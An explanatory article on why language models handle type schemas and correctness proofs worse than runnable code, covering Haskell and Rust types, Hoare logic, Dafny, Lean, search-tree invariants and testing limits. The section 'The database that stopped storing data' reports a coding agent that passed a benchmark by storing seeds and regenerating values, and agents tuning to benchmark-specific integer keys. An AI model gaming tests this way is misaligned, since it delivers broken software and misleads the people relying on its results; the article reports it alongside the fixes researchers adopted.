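# Why language models find correct type schemas and global correctness proofs harder than working code, in Haskell, Rust and verified programming

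## Types, specifications and machine-checked proofs

Language models can write working programs in most programming languages, but a program that runs is not always correct. Programmers can test it on sample inputs, or use a language with a strict type system, such as Haskell or Rust, whose compiler rejects many faulty programs before they run. They can also state formally what the program must do and prove that it does so on every input, with a computer checking the proof. Programmers who use language models have reported that the models are better at writing code that runs than at getting a complicated set of types right or proving a program correct.

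### Types and type checkers

A type classifies values by what a program may do with them. `Int` is the type of whole numbers, `String` is the type of text, and a function from whole numbers to truth values has the type `Int -> Bool`. A type checker, usually part of the compiler that translates source code into a runnable program, applies fixed rules to each expression. For example, if `f` has type `A -> B` and `x` has type `A`, then the function call `f x` has type `B`. A program is type-correct when the rules give every expression a type. If `isEven` has type `Int -> Bool`, the checker accepts `isEven 7` and rejects `isEven "seven"`. It rejects the second call even in a branch that is never reached, because the checker doesn't run the program.

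Some functions work the same way on many types. Reversing a list, for example, takes the same steps for numbers and for names. Such a function has a type scheme, which is a type with variables that stand for any type. The scheme for list reversal is "for every `a`, list of `a` to list of `a`". *Principal type-schemes for functional programs* (Damas and Milner, 1982) shows how a compiler can work out type schemes without help from the programmer. Its example is `map`, which applies a function `f` to each element of a list `s`. The algorithm gives each unknown type a fresh variable and collects equations from the code. The code applies `f` to elements of `s`, so `s` must be a list of whatever type `f` accepts. It puts the results into a new list, so the output must be a list of whatever type `f` returns. Those two types need not be equal, so the algorithm infers `(a -> b) -> [a] -> [b]`, where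 `[a]` means a list of `a`.

Damas and Milner proved that the scheme found this way is the most general one. Any other valid type for `map`, such as `(Int -> Bool) -> [Int] -> [Bool]`, is a special case of it. An algorithm can therefore always decide whether a program is type-correct. Their proof covers the core of ML. Haskell and Rust have features beyond that core, and programmers who use those features must write some types by hand.

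A type scheme can also carry constraints. Sorting requires elements that can be ordered, so a Haskell sorting function has the type `Ord a => [a] -> [a]`, which means it takes a list of values of any orderable type `a` and returns a list of the same type. `Ord` is a type class, a named set of operations that a type must supply. Rust's counterpart is the trait. In the Rust Book's *Defining Shared Behavior with Traits*, news articles and social media posts both implement a trait called `Summary`, which has one method that returns a short text. The function `notify` accepts anything that implements `Summary`, so a call that passes it a number does not compile. In a dynamically typed language, the same mistake would appear only when the program ran.

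Programmers define new types too, mostly by combining old ones. An algebraic data type lists the alternatives a value can take and the data that goes with each:

```haskell
data Payment = Cash Int | Card String Int
```

A `Payment` is either cash with an amount, or a card with a number and an amount. The type requires every card payment to have a card number, so functions that receive a `Payment` don't have to handle a missing one.

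A program's type schema is the whole set of these declarations, including their type variables and constraints, which must all fit together. (A type scheme, by contrast, belongs to a single function.) If someone adds a currency to `Card`, functions in other files may stop compiling. Designing a type schema therefore means finding declarations that work for all the code at once.

A program can type-check and still be incorrect. For example, a "sorting" function of type `Ord a => [a] -> [a]` can return its input unchanged or always return the empty list.

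### Tests, specifications and invariants

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, sorting 3, 1, 2 should give 1, 2, 3. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), C. A. R. Hoare described the usual practice of the time, still familiar today, in which programmers try particular cases, fix what fails, and believe the program will always work after a reasonably wide variety of successes. A passing test and a type-correct call are both local checks, because each covers only one run, function or expression. A global property concerns every input, or all the parts of a program acting together.

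Proving a global property requires writing it down first. A specification is a formal statement of what a program must do, usually a precondition (what must hold before the program runs) and a postcondition (what must hold afterwards). For sorting, the postcondition requires that the output is in ascending order and that it contains the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. Without the second requirement, a function that always returns the empty list would meet the specification.

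The standard notation {P} C {Q} means that if P holds before the command C runs, and C terminates, then Q holds afterwards. Hoare originally put the braces around the program; a course page from LEAP at Chapman gives the form now in use. One example is {x ≥ 0} x := x + 1 {x ≥ 1}. If P is impossible to satisfy, the specification is vacuous, because {P} C {Q} is then true of every program and a proof of it gives no useful information.

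Loops make proofs harder, because nobody knows in advance how many times a loop will run. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program starts with a remainder r = x and a quotient q = 0. As long as y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. At the end x should equal r + y × q, and r should be smaller than y. The proof rests on an invariant, a condition that every step must preserve, in this case x = r + y × q:

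- At the start the invariant holds, because x = x + y × 0.
- One pass preserves it, because (r − y) + y × (q + 1) = r + y × q.
- When the loop stops, its condition y ≤ r is false, so r < y.

When 7 is divided by 2, the pair (r, q) takes the values (7, 0), (5, 1), (3, 2) and (1, 3), and r + 2q is 7 each time. The argument covers every x and y and any number of passes, but it depends on finding the right invariant. The invariant "q is never negative" also holds throughout but does not help prove the result.

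The same program shows how a proof can establish less than people want. If y is 0, the loop never ends. Tests with positive divisors do not reveal this, and neither do the types, since 0 is a valid number. Hoare's proof still holds, because the triple specifies the result only if the program terminates. Hoare therefore called the property he had proved necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

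Invariants apply to data as well as loops. A bank's software may depend on no account balance ever being negative. Every operation can then rely on this condition but must also preserve it. A withdrawal function that allows a negative balance can break code that someone else wrote correctly.

### Compilers, verifiers and proof assistants

The Haskell and Rust compilers automatically check what their type systems can express, and most programmers who use them never write a specification. The types can still guarantee a lot. Rust's rules, for example, exclude data races, in which two threads of a program use the same memory without coordination.

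A verifier checks code against its specification. Dafny is a programming language with a verifier built in, and Verus is a verifier for Rust whose annotations, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), disappear from the compiled program. Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues (2025), in *MINIF2F-DAFNY*, explain the mechanism with a method `Max` that takes integers a and b and returns m. The postcondition requires that m ≥ a, that m ≥ b, and that m equals a or b. Dafny works backwards from the postcondition to the weakest condition under which the code is sure to end in a state that satisfies it. The claim that the precondition implies this condition is the proof obligation, a logical statement that someone or something must prove before the verifier accepts the program. For `Max` it comes down to two cases:

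- If a ≥ b, the code returns a, so a ≥ a, a ≥ b, and a must equal a or b.
- If a < b, the code returns b, so b ≥ a, b ≥ b, and b must equal a or b.

Dafny passes the obligation to Z3, an automatic solver for formulas about things such as arithmetic and arrays. Z3 looks for values that would make the obligation false. If it proves that there are none, the method is verified. Dafny can then translate the verified program into an ordinary programming language. The Dafny reference manual lists C#, Java, JavaScript, Go and C++.

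Dafny also requires proof that loops end, so it would reject Hoare's division program without the precondition y > 0. With that precondition, every call to the division routine needs a proof that the divisor is positive, and the caller may need a precondition of its own to provide it.

When Z3 fails, the programmer supplies hints such as intermediate assertions, loop invariants or lemmas (smaller statements to prove first). *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) calls writing these annotations the main bottleneck in formal software development. Failures can also be hard to interpret. The course notes *Lectures 6 and 7*, on Hoare logic, list three possible causes: incorrect code, an incorrect specification, or merely an incomplete proof.

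Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) work with proofs written out in full. The user builds a proof with commands called tactics, and after each one the system shows what remains to be proved and which facts are available. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) cites this feedback as a reason to have language models work in Lean, where an unfinished proof gives more information than a solver that reports only that it failed. A small program called the kernel checks every step of the finished proof. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, told Lorica (*When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, 2026) that trusting a Lean result requires trusting only the kernel, and that users can export a proof and run other, independent checkers on it.

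A proof in Lean tends to take more work than one in Dafny. Bakšys and colleagues compare proofs in both languages of a 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad problem, which is to show that 21n + 4 and 14n + 3 share no factor greater than 1. Dafny needs no hints, while a Lean proof by an AI system takes more than twenty lines. The gap is not always this large, because Lean also has automation. On 244 competition and textbook problems, Dafny solved 95 unaided and Lean's strongest solver-like tactic solved 79, including 12 that Dafny missed.

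Dafny's convenience comes with a larger trusted base, meaning everything that must be right for a checked proof to establish its claim. *AlgoVeri* (2026) points out that a Dafny result depends on a large body of software, whereas a Lean proof rests on a small kernel. When a theorem concerns real software, however, Lean's trusted base includes more than the kernel. Proving something in Lean about a Rust program requires a formal model, a mathematical description of how Rust programs behave, which may contain mistakes. The specification may also be wrong. *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* (Fedorin, 2026) separates the question of whether the code matches the specification from the question of whether anyone wanted that specification.

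Nearly all these languages also have features that switch off a check or assume what should be proved. Dafny, for instance, lets a user mark a lemma as an axiom, and the verifier then accepts it without proof.

### Propositions as types

Type checking and proof checking are closer relatives than they look. Wadler, in *Propositions as Types* (2015), sets out the correspondence between them: a proposition corresponds to a type, and a proof of the proposition corresponds to a program of that type. "A and B" matches the type of pairs, since a proof of it consists of a proof of A together with a proof of B. "A or B" matches a type with two alternatives, like `Payment` above. "If A then B" matches the type of functions from A to B. So the Haskell function

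```haskell
swap (x, y) = (y, x)
```

has the type `(a, b) -> (b, a)`, and it is also a proof that "A and B" implies "B and A".

Most Haskell types correspond to uninteresting propositions. Interesting ones need dependent types, which can mention values. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* gives the example of a matrix multiplication whose type requires the number of columns in one matrix to equal the number of rows in the other. In Lean or Rocq, a type can express "for every list, the output of this function is in ascending order", and a program of that type is a proof of the statement.

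In Haskell, the correspondence also allows false statements to be "proved". The definition `f x = f x` runs forever, yet it has the type `a -> b`, which would mean "anything implies anything". Lean accepts a recursive definition as a proof only if the recursion is shown to end.

Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, warns against making too much of the correspondence between propositions and types. He notes in *Propositions as types* (2023) that the main proof assistants keep the two distinct. One reason is that mathematicians rarely care which proof of a statement they have, whereas two programs of type `Int -> Int` can do entirely different things. This is consistent with the account of Lean and Rocq above. In both systems, proofs are still terms that a type checker examines, but propositions form a category of their own. For verified code, what matters is that checking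 a finished proof is mechanical, much like checking types, while finding the proof may be arbitrarily hard.

### The coding agent and the whole program

A language model seldom writes code in one attempt. It usually works inside a coding agent, software that gives the model tools and returns their output to it. In OpenAI's Codex, the model either answers the user or requests a tool call, such as a command to run (Bolin 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The agent runs the command, appends the output to the model's input and queries the model again, until the model stops requesting tools. When asked to fix failing tests, Claude Code runs the tests, reads the errors, finds and reads the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. A compiler, a verifier or a proof assistant can take the place of the tests. In the basic form of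 the loop, according to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, work ends when the model judges the task complete or needs more context.

In *Local Reasoning for Global Properties* (2026), the programmer Laurence Tratt reports that AI often writes excellent single functions but has much more trouble when the code requires understanding the whole program. The main symptom Tratt describes is needless defensive checks, such as a function testing whether a list is empty when its only caller has already done so. The code runs correctly, but the AI had not worked out which conditions hold at that point. Tratt's account is based on personal experience, not measurement, and allows that the problem may soon disappear.

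In January 2026, a Hacker News user called antonvs wrote, in reply to drrotmos, that AI struggles to get the types right in Rust programs with "non-trivial type schemas", and similarly in Haskell, because proving correctness properties globally is harder than making a program work. Others in the thread disagreed. One argued that Rust's type system makes global properties easier to prove than in C. drrotmos liked working with a model in Rust because the compiler rejects ugly hacks that would otherwise fail at run time.

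Both sides may be right, because a strict checker is harder to satisfy but also gives the model more information. The loop improves a program only where some tool reports an error. If the tests for the division program never try 0, they report nothing, and the model has no reason to continue. A verifier reports the missing case, but fixing it may require a new precondition, an invariant that nobody has thought of yet, or changes to every caller. This leaves the question of why a model that can produce a running program in this loop may still fail to establish a property of the whole program.

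## Why a program that runs is far from a proof that it is correct

One failed run refutes the claim that a program is correct on every input, but successful runs prove it only if together they cover every possible input.

Tests can sometimes prove that a program is correct. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers x and y and should output (x + y) mod 256. It has only 256 × 256 = 65,536 pairs of inputs, so a computer can try them all, and if every test passes, the results amount to a proof. A 64-bit adder has 2^128 pairs, about 3.4 × 10^38, which is too many to try. Programs that take lists or text have no largest input.

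Many programs also keep data between calls, so the order of the calls matters. A data structure with five operations allows 5^10 sequences of ten calls, nearly ten million, even ignoring their arguments. A proof can avoid checking each sequence by using an invariant. If the invariant holds at the start and every operation preserves it, it holds after any sequence of calls, however long.

### A search tree with its keys negated

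A binary search tree stores entries, each with a key and a value. Every node holds one entry and has a left and a right subtree, either of which may be empty. In Haskell the type can look like this:

```haskell
data Tree v = Leaf | Node (Tree v) Int v (Tree v)
```

The tree depends on the ordering invariant that, at every node, all keys in the left subtree are smaller than the node's key and all keys in the right subtree are larger. A lookup compares the given key with the node's key. It goes left if the given key is smaller, goes right if it is larger, and stops if they are equal. An insertion follows the same path and puts the new entry where the path ends. In a balanced tree with a million entries, a lookup takes about twenty comparisons because each one rules out a whole subtree, which is safe only while the ordering invariant holds.

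Inserting the keys 2, 3 and 1 gives a tree with 2 at the root, 1 on the left and 3 on the right. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that negates every key, and a model writes this:

```haskell
negateKeys :: Tree v -> Tree v
negateKeys Leaf = Leaf
negateKeys (Node l k v r) =
  Node (negateKeys l) (negate k) v (negateKeys r)
```

The function type-checks, runs and keeps every value. Its result has −2 at the root, −1 on the left and −3 on the right.

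| Key | Path of the lookup | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | equal to the root | found |
| −1 | larger than −2, so right; larger than −3, so right again, to an empty subtree | not found |
| −3 | smaller than −2, so left; smaller than −1, so left again, to an empty subtree | not found |

Two of the three entries are still in the tree, but lookups no longer reach them. The lookup code is correct and has not changed. The new function, which may be in another file, broke the ordering that lookups depend on. The compiler cannot detect this because the tree type's definition does not include the ordering, as Lean's *Binary Search Trees* points out about its own version of this data structure. The fix is to swap the subtrees as well, with `Node (negateKeys r) (negate k) v (negateKeys l)`. The repaired function has the same type as the faulty one.

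Haskell programmers can mistake running code for correct code when they use `mapKeysMonotonic`, which applies a function to every key of a map. Its type, `(k1 -> k2) -> Map k1 a -> Map k2 a`, allows `negate`, but the function passed in must be strictly increasing. *RIO.Map.Unchecked*, a page on the Haskell package archive Hackage, states this requirement and adds, "The precondition is not checked." The module's source code warns that breaking such a precondition can leave the map invalid and make other operations misbehave. *Data.Map.mapKeysMonotonic is a misleading name* describes a subtler case, in which a user's function sent both 1 and 2 to 2. That function never decreases, so it is monotonic in the usual sense, but the resulting map was invalid.

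### Strengthening the invariant

You can prove that a lookup finds what was just inserted without using the ordering invariant. *Binary Search Trees*, a textbook chapter with proofs in Coq, proves this property for every tree, ordered or not, because insertion and lookup follow the same path. If a program inserts −1 into the negated tree above, the new entry goes to the right of −3, and a lookup finds it there. The old entry for −1 is still on the left, where a lookup can't reach it, so the tree now contains the key twice. A test that inserts a key and looks it up would pass on this broken tree, and a proof of the same property would not expose the problem either.

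A more useful property is that looking up the key of any entry in the tree finds that entry. The natural proof is by induction, which means assuming the property for the two subtrees and deriving it for the whole tree. If an entry with key k is in the left subtree, then by assumption a lookup that starts in that subtree finds it. But a lookup that starts at the root goes left only if k is smaller than the root's key, and the assumption doesn't guarantee that. The proof cannot be completed because the property is false for the negated tree.

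The proof works if we also assume that the tree is ordered. Then k must be smaller than the root's key, so the lookup goes left. The left subtree is also ordered, so the induction hypothesis applies to it. The same argument works for the right subtree.

The theorem now holds only for ordered trees. To rely on it, a programmer must also prove that every operation that returns a tree returns an ordered one. For insertion, the obvious induction fails again. If the new key is smaller than the root's, the entry goes into the left subtree, which is still ordered afterwards by the induction hypothesis. But the whole tree is ordered only if all keys on the left are still smaller than the root's, and the hypothesis does not include this. The textbook chapter proves it with a helper lemma: if a condition holds for every entry in a tree and for the new entry, it holds for every entry after the insertion.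 Here the condition is that the key is smaller than the root's.

No such proof exists for the faulty `negateKeys`. In a fully verified program, the proof would fail at the new function before any lookup went wrong. Without verification, whoever wrote `negateKeys` would have to know about an invariant that may not be written anywhere in the code.

Real data structures have longer invariants. A red-black tree rearranges itself after insertions so that no path becomes much longer than the others. In Toccata's *Red-black trees*, a verified implementation, one rebalancing function requires both subtrees to be ordered and on the correct sides of the key. The proof must show that the result is ordered, contains the right entries and meets a balance condition. Insertion in this tree does rely on the ordering. Three such conditions and ten operations give thirty things to prove, and a fourth condition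 adds ten more, some about functions that nobody has changed. A model writing one more function for such a tree can work mostly from the types of the functions it calls, but to prove the whole implementation correct, it has to find conditions that are strong enough to be useful and that all ten operations preserve.

### How much passing tests can establish

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently at random, and the program passes on all of them. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n passes is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

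(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 passing tests, the failure rate could still be 0.3%. After a million, it could be three in a million, and at that rate a service that handles a billion requests a day would fail about 3,000 times daily.

The bound applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. The database company DoltHub (2026) reports that coding agents on its DoltLite project had optimized the database for tables with integer keys because the benchmark used those. New tests with text keys exposed a performance problem that the old tests could not reveal. Attackers choose their inputs deliberately, so those inputs are even less like a random sample.

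The calculation also assumes that the program was finished before anyone sampled the tests. An agent that edits code until a fixed set of tests passes breaks this assumption, because the passes partly result from the editing. Krentsel and colleagues therefore recommend a final evaluation on inputs the agent has not worked with.

Random tests rarely catch faults that only a few inputs trigger, such as the one in the repaired `negateKeys`. On a 64-bit machine, Haskell's `Int` normally runs from −2^63 to 2^63 − 1. Since 2^63 is out of range, negating −2^63 gives −2^63 again. If a tree has 0 at the root and −2^63 on the left, the repaired function moves −2^63 to the right of 0, even though it is still the smaller key, and a lookup for it fails.

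A key drawn uniformly at random has a 1 in 2^64 chance of being −2^63, and a billion random keys have about a 1 in 18 billion chance of including it. Lowering the 3/n bound to 1 in 2^64 would take 5.5 × 10^19 tests, or about 1.75 million years at a million tests per second. A tester who tries the smallest integer finds the fault at once. So does anyone who attempts the proof with an accurate definition of `Int`, because the proof depends on the rule "if a < b, then −b < −a", which is false when a is −2^63.

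### A thousand steps in a row

A large program or a long proof is correct only if every step is correct. If a model gets each of a thousand independent steps right with probability 0.999, it gets them all right with probability 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. At 0.99 per step, that falls to about 0.00004. For a 0.95 chance of getting everything right, it would need about 0.99995 per step. Real errors are seldom independent, so these numbers can't be used to predict how often a model fails.

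A running program can hide such errors. If one step in a thousand is wrong, the program may still pass every test that does not depend on that step. A proof with one wrong step is invalid, and a proof assistant rejects it.

The same strictness makes long proofs feasible, because the model can retry a wrong step instead of building on it. Suppose a checker reports every wrong step and the model may try each step twice. If each attempt fails with probability 0.001, both fail with probability one in a million, and all thousand steps succeed with probability 0.999. With unlimited attempts, even a model that is right half the time would need only about 2,000 attempts in total. Without the checker, its chance of getting all thousand steps right would be 1 in 2^1000.

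Errors that the checker misses still accumulate. If it catches nine in ten wrong steps and the model retries those, the chance that all thousand steps are right rises from 0.37 to about 0.90. The Haskell compiler, however, catches no violations of the tree's ordering, so those errors accumulate as before. Retrying also helps only if each attempt has some chance of success, so a model that never produces the right invariant will fail however often it tries.

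The data compression program lean-zip is written in Lean with a proof that decompressing compressed data always returns the original. Lorica (2026) reports in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* that AI agents repeatedly changed the code to make it faster. Lean rechecked the proof after each change, and a change that broke the proof could not be accepted until the proof worked again. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 for a Rust implementation, although other libraries were faster still and lean-zip used more memory. The proof did not make the program faster, but it kept later optimizations from building on earlier errors that would violate the proved property.

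Datadog, a company that makes monitoring software, reports that its agent, working without such checks, built a server compatible with the Redis database within a few hours. The server compiled and passed its tests, but many details were subtly wrong, and the team at first had no way to detect the errors.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it meets a given specification. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to every property that depends only on what a program computes, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it.

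No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it sorts every list correctly. If one could, it could also be used to decide whether an arbitrary program Q eventually stops. We would build a new program that runs Q, ignores the result and then sorts its own input. The new program sorts correctly if and only if Q stops, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide whether every program stops.

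People can still prove a particular program correct. Hoare's division program has a proof of a few lines, and Krentsel and colleagues cite seL4, an operating-system kernel, and IronFleet, a distributed-systems project, as proofs about real software. Checking a finished proof also remains mechanical.

Automatic tools cannot confirm every correct program. A type checker always gives an answer, but it rejects some programs that would run without errors. A verifier like Dafny may fail to verify a proof obligation that is true. There are also programs whose correctness a given sound proof system can neither prove nor disprove. Otherwise a computer could settle every case by searching through all possible proofs, which no algorithm can do.

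Ordinary software rarely gets near that limit, because its programmers usually had some reason to expect it to work, and a proof is that reason written out in full. The theorem also applies equally to people and language models, so it can't explain why models find proofs harder than working code. The practical difficulty is finding the right invariants and lemmas, which may take a very long time even when a short proof exists.

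### The database that stopped storing data

*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) reports that a coding agent made a database about six times faster by no longer storing the data. The paper's system, Jitskit, uses AI agents to write key-value stores, which are simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. The agents propose a design, implement it, test its correctness and speed, and try again.

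After about twelve rounds without progress, the speed jumped. A surprised human reviewer read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that reads values. The benchmark, YCSB, computed each test value from the key and a small seed. The agent's program stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value whenever the benchmark requested it. The returned bytes matched what the benchmark had written, so the correctness checks passed.

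The gain came from memory. In the paper's example specification, the store holds 250 million values of 100 bytes each, or 25 GB in total, but may use only 8 GB of memory. Seeds of 16 bytes for the same keys take up 4 GB, which fits within that limit.

The correctness condition, that reading a key must return the last value written to it, was sensible. Nobody could prove that the agent's program meets this condition if a value can be any 100 bytes, because there are 2^800 such values and only 2^128 seeds. Different values would have to share a seed, and the program would return the wrong one for at least some of them. The tests never revealed this because all their values came from the generator, and a proof limited to those values would also have succeeded. Krentsel and colleagues therefore fault the set-up both for not requiring the program to store arbitrary values and for using test values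 that were predictable in a way that real data need not be.

Jitskit found a similar shortcut on another workload, where all the keys were whole numbers packed closely together. The agent used each key directly as an array index. With text keys or widely spaced numbers, different keys would have shared an index, and the store would have silently returned wrong results.

Liu and colleagues responded with better tests. They recommend using values with hidden randomness, chosen afresh for each run, and checking behaviour after a restart or under memory pressure. They also added an auditor, an agent that periodically inspects the code for shortcuts and writes new tests against them. The resulting stores passed all the tests and were faster than the best existing system on all 18 specifications, by up to 4.6 times. This shows that such failures can be fixed with better testing. In the first case,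 though, a person noticed the problem, and only because the improvement looked too good, so a gain of 10% might have attracted no attention.

### What tests do well

A test can take one line to write and a fraction of a second to run. It doesn't need a full specification, because programmers can often recognize a wrong answer even when they can't define correct behavior in general. It also runs the compiled program on a real machine, whereas a proof covers only what its formal model includes.

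Tests are good at finding common faults. If a program fails on 1% of inputs, the probability that a thousand random tests all miss the fault is only 0.00004. The faulty `negateKeys` is even easier to catch if the test checks the right property. The property "after negation, a lookup finds the negative of every key that was in the tree" fails on every tree with two or more keys.

In property-based testing, the programmer writes such a property and describes the kind of input, and a tool generates inputs to search for a counterexample. Anthropic notes that the programmer then does not have to think of every edge case. Models can also help write the properties and tests. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that reads Python code and its documentation, infers properties that should hold, and writes and runs the tests. The agent found bugs in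 packages across the Python ecosystem. An inferred property may be wrong or too weak, but a counterexample to it at least gives a person something definite to examine.

Programmers can also test an invariant without proving it. The `valid` function in Haskell's map library checks whether a map's internal structure is correct, and the user who was surprised by `mapKeysMonotonic` used it to show that the map was broken. A test suite can call such a function after every operation. Datadog reports that on later projects, once its invariants were explicit and continuously checked, the agent could safely work faster than people could review its code. These checks cover only the executions that the tests reach, but they catch a broken invariant at the operation that broke it, before a lookup elsewhere fails.

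## What Haskell's types prove and what they leave open

Haskell's compiler missed the fault in `negateKeys` because the tree's type does not specify the ordering. Haskell has several ways to write more precise types. The table compares them using a function that should sort [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 2]. For each kind of type, it gives a wrong result that the function could still return.

| What the type says about the function | Wrong result that still fits |
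|---|---|
| It turns a list of whole numbers into a list of whole numbers | [7] |
| It does this for lists of any element type | [] |
| It does this for any element type that has an order | [2, 1, 2] |
| Its output is as long as its input | [2, 2, 2] |
| Its output is in ascending order | [] |
| Its output is in ascending order, as long as the input, and has the same set of elements | [1, 1, 2] |
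| Its output is in ascending order and contains each element as often as the input does | none, if the function returns |

### Free theorems

A function of type `[Int] -> [Int]` can add 1 to every number, always return the empty list, or always return `[7]`. The more general type `[a] -> [a]` excludes more programs. The function must work for every type `a`, so its code can't add to an element or compare two elements. Milewski (2014), in *parametricity money for nothing and theorems for free*, concludes that such a function can only rearrange, duplicate or remove elements.

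Wadler (1989), in *Theorems for free!*, derives a precise version of this claim from the type alone. For every function r of type `[a] -> [a]` and every function f:

map f (r xs) = r (map f xs)

If r has type `[a] -> [a]`, applying a function f to each element of a list and then applying r gives the same list as applying r first and then f to each element. A function that keeps only the odd numbers breaks this rule, so it cannot have type `[a] -> [a]`. For example, keeping the odd numbers in [1, 2, 3] and then adding 1 to each gives [2, 4], while adding 1 first gives [2, 3, 4], and keeping the odd numbers then gives [3].

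The proof treats a type as a relation between values:

- Two lists are related if they have the same length and the elements at each position are related.
- Two functions are related if they turn related inputs into related outputs.
- A polymorphic function is related to itself, whatever relation we choose for its type variable. This is the parametricity theorem, which Wadler proves by going through the typing rules one at a time.

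If the relation is "y equals f x", the list xs is related to map f xs. Since r is related to itself, r xs is related to r (map f xs). Each element of r (map f xs) is therefore f applied to the corresponding element of r xs, which proves the equation.

The equation also shows why r can only rearrange, drop or repeat elements. Take any three elements x₀, x₁ and x₂, and let f turn each position i into xᵢ. Then [x₀, x₁, x₂] is map f [0, 1, 2], so r [x₀, x₁, x₂] equals map f (r [0, 1, 2]). The list r [0, 1, 2] can't contain a 7, for example, because changing f at 7 would then change the right side of the equation but not the left. So r [0, 1, 2] contains only positions, and it determines what r does to every list of three elements. If a single test shows that r [0, 1, 2] is [2, 1, 0], then r reverses all lists of three elements, whatever their type. An empty input has no positions, so the output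 must be empty too, as *Polynomial Size Analysis of First-Order Shapely Functions* (2009) proves for functions that always return.

The same theorem rules out sorting. Sorting [1, 2] and then negating each element gives [−1, −2], but negating first and then sorting gives [−2, −1].

With the type `Ord a => [a] -> [a]`, the function may compare elements. Wadler shows that type classes keep the free theorem but restrict f to functions that respect the class's operations. For `Ord`, f must preserve the order, as the function passed to `mapKeysMonotonic` must. Negation reverses the order, so it can no longer be used to rule out sorting. The result can depend only on how the elements compare. Three distinct elements can come in six orders, so six tests show what the function does to every list of that kind. Ten distinct elements would require 3,628,800 tests.

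The free theorem holds for every function with the same type as sorting, so it cannot distinguish sorting from the identity function or from a function that removes adjacent duplicates.

### Lengths and bounds in types

A generalized algebraic data type, or GADT, lets each constructor declare its own result type. The standard example is a list whose type includes its length:

```haskell
data Nat = Z | S Nat

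data Vec (n :: Nat) a where
  Nil  :: Vec Z a
  Cons :: a -> Vec n a -> Vec (S n) a
```

`Z` is zero and `S n` is n + 1, so `Vec (S (S Z)) Int` is the type of lists of exactly two integers. `Cons` adds one element and raises the length by one. When a function pattern-matches on `Cons`, the compiler can infer that the list's length is not zero.

A sorting function of type `Ord a => Vec n a -> Vec n a` must return as many elements as it received. *Developing Programs and Proofs Spontaneously using GADT* builds part of a merge sort in this style and says that the types show "merely" that the length is preserved. A function that fills the output with copies of the first element also has this type, and its output is even in ascending order.

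In *Hasochism*, Lindley and McBride put the order into the type instead. Their ordered list type includes a lower and an upper bound. To put x at the front, the code must prove that x is at least the lower bound, and x then becomes the lower bound for the rest of the list. Their merge function compares the two front elements, and the result includes evidence of which is smaller. GHC, the main Haskell compiler, uses this evidence to find the remaining proofs by searching for type-class instances, so the merge function looks like ordinary code, with no visible proof.

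Lindley and McBride's sorting function takes a plain list of numbers and returns an ordered list, so a function that always returns the empty list also has the right type. The program must also convert each number into a form that can appear in a type. As they point out, no type guarantees that the converted number equals the original, so a program that sorted the wrong numbers would still compile.

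### Refinement types

A refinement type adds a logical condition to an ordinary type. For example, `{v:Int | v > 0}` is the type of positive integers. Liquid Haskell, a plugin for GHC, reads such types from special comments and sends the resulting proof obligations to an automatic solver such as Z3. *From Safety To Termination And Back* (Vazou, Seidel and Jhala, 2014) gives division a type that requires a positive divisor. If x and y are known only to be non-negative, Liquid Haskell rejects x divided by y because y could be zero, a case that Hoare's proof of the division program did not cover. It accepts x divided by y + 1.

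The programmer usually writes only the types of whole functions, and Liquid Haskell infers the conditions on the code inside them. *An Introduction to Liquid Haskell* (Peña, 2017) describes the method. The tool starts with templates such as "v ≥ 0" and "v < the length of ⋆", taken mostly from the programmer's own annotations, and replaces ⋆ with the variables available at each point in the code. It then tries the strongest combination of the resulting conditions and weakens it step by step until every proof obligation holds. The search always ends because there are finitely many combinations. It can fail on a correct program if the proof needs a condition that is not among the templates, or one that joins two of them with "or".

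With a type for ascending lists, Liquid Haskell accepts Peña's insertion sort and merge sort but at first rejects quicksort. Quicksort picks an element x, sorts the smaller and larger elements separately, and joins the two results with x in between. The type of the joining function required only that both lists be sorted, which would allow it to join [1, 5] and [2, 6] around 3 and return [1, 5, 3, 2, 6]. The type must also require that everything in the left list is at most x and everything in the right list is at least x. The proof about search trees needed the same kind of strengthening.

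The type must also require the output to have the same contents as the input, and this requirement is easy to get slightly wrong. UCSD's *Case Study* sets three goals for a verified insertion sort: the output has the same size as the input, contains the same elements, and is in increasing order. It describes the elements as a set, which does not record repetition, so a function that turned [2, 1, 2] into [1, 1, 2] would meet all three goals.

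Hackage's *MergeSort* uses bags, which record how often each element occurs:

```haskell
{-@ sort :: (Ord a) => xs:[a] -> OListBag a (bag xs) @-}
```

This type requires an ordered list with the same bag of elements as the input `xs`. Only one list qualifies, apart from the order of elements that compare as equal, so every function of this type that returns a result sorts correctly. The type does not limit the running time. The insertion sort in Hackage's *ListSort* has an equivalent type but usually takes far more steps than merge sort on long lists.

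### Programs that never return

The definition `f x = f x`, which loops forever and "proves" false propositions, also type-checks as a sorting function, even when the type requires the input and output vectors to have equal length. So does a function that returns `undefined`, a standard value that belongs to every type and stops the program with an error when evaluated. A Haskell type therefore guarantees only that any value the program produces has that type.

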